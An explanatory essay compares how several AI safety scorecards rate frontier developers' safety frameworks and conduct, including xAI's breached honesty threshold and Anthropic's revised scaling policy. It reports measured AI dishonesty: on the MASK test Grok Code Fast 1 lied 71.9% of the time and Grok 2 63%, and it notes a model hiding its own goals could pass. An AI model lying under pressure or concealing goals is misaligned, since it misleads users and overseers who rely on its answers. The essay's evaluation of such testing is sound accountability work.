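Two scorecards can rank the same companies in opposite orders without either being wrong, because they measure different things at different times. Meta and Google DeepMind are an example.

| | Meta | Google DeepMind | What it measures | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Tracker | Partial | Probably fulfilled | Whether the company kept its pledge | February 2025 |
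| AI Lab Watch | 5% | 21% | Action against extreme risks | July 2025 |
| SaferAI's ratings | 21% | 20% | Strength of written commitments | Before February 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | D+ | C | Responsible conduct overall | July 2026 |

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point in SaferAI's ratings because of how its framework is worded. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Meta makes more explicit promises about modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta scored 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, because it describes concrete threats and how each could end in catastrophe.

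Meta's lead over Google DeepMind depends on how SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria. Meta scores higher on identifying risks (23% to 22%), analysing them (27% to 21%) and governance (15% to 12%), but Google DeepMind scores higher on treating risks (27% to 20%). SaferAI counts the groups equally, but if it counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would lead by about 21.8% to 21%.

In October 2024 Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score from SaferAI, Semafor reported. Meta then published a framework and SaferAI stopped counting other documents, both of which helped Meta relative to Google DeepMind.

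Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch does count research and testing. They supplied about 16 of Google DeepMind's 21 points, which explains most of its lead over Meta there. (SaferAI quotes the score as 20%, a difference too small to matter.)

The gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in the AI Safety Index also comes mostly from areas other than their frameworks. In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing and Meta a D+. For current harms, it gave them a C and a D-, and reviewers cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. Their grades for frameworks alone were C and C-, almost as close as SaferAI's scores.

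Even that narrow comparison has changed between editions. Google DeepMind and Meta tied at D+ on frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition. By December, Google DeepMind had risen to C+, while Meta remained at D+. Meta then published a more detailed framework, while reviewers criticized both companies for retreating from promises to pause. One expert also joined the panel for the 2026 edition, so a small change in a grade may partly reflect the change in the panel.

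The tracker's verdicts are harder to explain. The Midas Project named Meta among the companies that had missed part of the pledge, but did not say in its press release which part. Google probably passed, since Cohere and Naver are more likely to have received the remaining "partial" verdicts. Yet both Meta and Google had given themselves escape clauses, and METR later found all nine of its common elements in both frameworks. A single missing component could explain the difference, so the verdicts are poor evidence that Google's framework was much better.

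The best reading of all four results is that Google DeepMind does more safety work than Meta and discloses more about it, but that the two companies' written commitments are about equally strong.

### When the scorecards agree

All four scorecards put Anthropic first, and that agreement has some value because they assessed companies differently. Stein-Perlman credited Anthropic mainly for testing and research. SaferAI now ignores both unless a company commits to them in its framework, and Anthropic's highest SaferAI score was 49%, for governance.

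The scorecards share much of their evidence because most of it comes from the companies. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. If Anthropic misreported a test, several scorecards could repeat the mistake, and their agreement would make the result look better established than it was. Anthropic also publishes a lot, which gives assessors more to reward.

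Agreement between SaferAI's ratings and the index's grades for frameworks adds even less evidence, because the index's experts worked partly from SaferAI's evidence. An error in SaferAI's reading of a framework could affect both results. Differences in the marks can still reflect separate judgement. For example, SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, and the index's panel put Meta just behind.

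A reader who wants a second opinion on a company's framework is therefore better off reading the framework itself before using the index to supplement SaferAI's score. AI Lab Watch is a more independent check on SaferAI, but it covers a broader question.

### How much depends on judgement

Johnston warned readers not to take the tracker's grades too seriously, and the same caution applies to the other graded scorecards. SaferAI, for example, concedes that the distinction between "partially addressed", worth 25%, and "moderately addressed", worth 50%, is not always clear.

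The index's experts sometimes drew different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. When they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of complaints could mean that employees are free to speak or that they are too afraid to.

Even METR, which gives no grades, has to decide whether a vague passage contains a threshold.

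### A promise on paper and a model in use

Only a company's later decisions show whether it kept the promises in its framework. One such decision was xAI's release of Grok Code Fast 1, a week after the company set its 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then ask again in a situation that encourages a false answer. In one scenario, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. An answer that contradicts the model's earlier one counts as a lie.

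xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gives the model's dishonesty rate as 71.9% without mentioning the limit. xAI argued that the result raised no "serious concerns" because the model was for coding and few people would use it as a general-purpose assistant. Gallagher's summary, that xAI thought the threshold did not apply, is a fair reading of this argument, but xAI did not put it that way.

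The excuse is weak. The framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI ran most of its usual safety tests on this one because, as it acknowledged in the same card, people could use the model as a general-purpose chatbot. If the possibility of general use justified the test, it is hard to see why the result should not count.

AI Lab Watch pointed out the breach, and the technology news site The Information reported it the same week California's governor signed a law requiring large developers to follow their own safety policies. Stein-Perlman told the site that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the number that showed the breach but had not compared it with the threshold.

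SaferAI's ratings and METR's comparison cover only the frameworks, so a breach like this does not affect them. For analysing and evaluating risk, SaferAI gave xAI 21%, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The index's panel also considered what companies do in practice, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to a decision about release.

The tracker falls in between. Johnston considered companies' conduct where he had evidence of it, but several frameworks were only days old when he graded them, so he had little conduct to assess.

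### How quickly the results age

The tracker's published totals date from February 2025, a year before Anthropic rewrote the framework that had earned the highest grade. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February 2026 drops the commitment to pause that had been in the policy from the start. Reviewers for the index described what remained as a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

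Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed a threshold, it might have had to slow down while its rivals continued. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but the rule gave the company a reason to find its own models harmless.

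Another defence is that Anthropic never made an unconditional promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This fairly corrects anyone who thought the policy was irrevocable. It also means that the verdict "fulfilled" applied to a promise that Anthropic could withdraw.

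The revision retreated on some points, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports and rules for having outsiders review them. A scorecard that measures transparency could give credit for these, while one that measures whether a company must stop would count the revision as a loss. The index's experts criticized the change but still gave Anthropic a B- for its framework, the best grade of the nine companies.

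Of the results compared here, only the 2026 index's grades reflect the revision. Even frequent updates may not keep a scorecard current, since Anthropic issued three more versions between April and the end of May.

Conduct can also be better than the text suggests. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might extend the delay if the company had not made enough progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily to meet them.

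*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. That counts against Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction that investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. But six weeks is a short time, and an open-ended pause would be a much harder test. A discretionary delay also does not replace the old commitment, because Anthropic is free to decide differently next time.

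### Companies that write their own standard

The Seoul commitments require each company to choose its own thresholds. A company that sets a strict, measurable limit risks breaking it, while a breach of a vague limit is hard to prove. The tracker's verdicts have this problem because they test whether a company kept its promises, although a weak promise can still receive a low letter grade.

xAI's threshold was generous as well as measurable. As AI Lab Watch explains, a model does not have to be honest in the other half of cases, since it may also evade the question or refuse to answer. An earlier xAI model, Grok 2, lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time. MASK also measures whether a model will lie to satisfy a request. A model that hides goals of its own could pass.

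xAI kept the threshold in its December 2025 framework. It is absent from the version that xAI put into effect on 30 June 2026, which contains no numerical limit at all. If xAI released another model with a score of 71.9% today, it would break no published number. Removing a bad threshold can be an improvement, but xAI replaced this one with a general promise to keep risks "acceptable", which outsiders cannot check.

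SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and the index are less vulnerable to companies raising their scores by promising less, because they apply their own standards. For example, SaferAI scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. However, a company can reasonably reply that it never agreed to those standards.

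### What Watchtower adds

The Midas Project uses Watchtower, its dashboard of changes to companies' policies and alleged violations, to address ageing results and broken promises. Two cases from February 2026 show what it can detect.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the requirement covered only models that could also act autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler,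 found the wording clear.

In Google's case, an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations if performance increased materially. When The Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven.

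A log like this is more useful than an old grade to someone who wants to know whether a company is keeping its commitments now. It still depends on judgement, as the dispute over OpenAI's wording shows, and on what companies disclose. If xAI had kept its MASK score private, nobody outside the company could have reported the breach. The number of entries is also a poor way to rank companies, because critics can find more to fault in a company that promises and publishes more.

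### Legal duties and the case against fixed rules

Laws can penalize companies for breaking their promises. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them. In California, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. Gallagher thinks a fine of this size will hardly deter a company such as OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

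These laws let companies decide most of what goes into the required documents. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. Gallagher says this document is legally binding and the Responsible Scaling Policy is not. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive, so Anthropic's 34% is a poor guide to what California can enforce.

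The European code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. SaferAI notes that some of these criteria resemble its own, so its ratings may give some indication of where a company will struggle to comply, but SaferAI did not design the ratings to test legal compliance.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, thinks the flexibility of California's law is arguably a strength. According to Gallagher, he argues that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead. xAI's threshold supports part of his case. If lawmakers had copied it into a statute in 2025, they would have given legal force to a test that provides little information about catastrophic risk. But xAI's choice of that threshold also shows why a company should not be the only judge of its own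 standard.

Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers should not write the technical rules, and proposes that an independent body do so, as happens in accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit board of specialists, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have suggested a version for AI in which the government decides what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. Gallagher thinks an audit without such standards would add little, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its own compliance framework easily.
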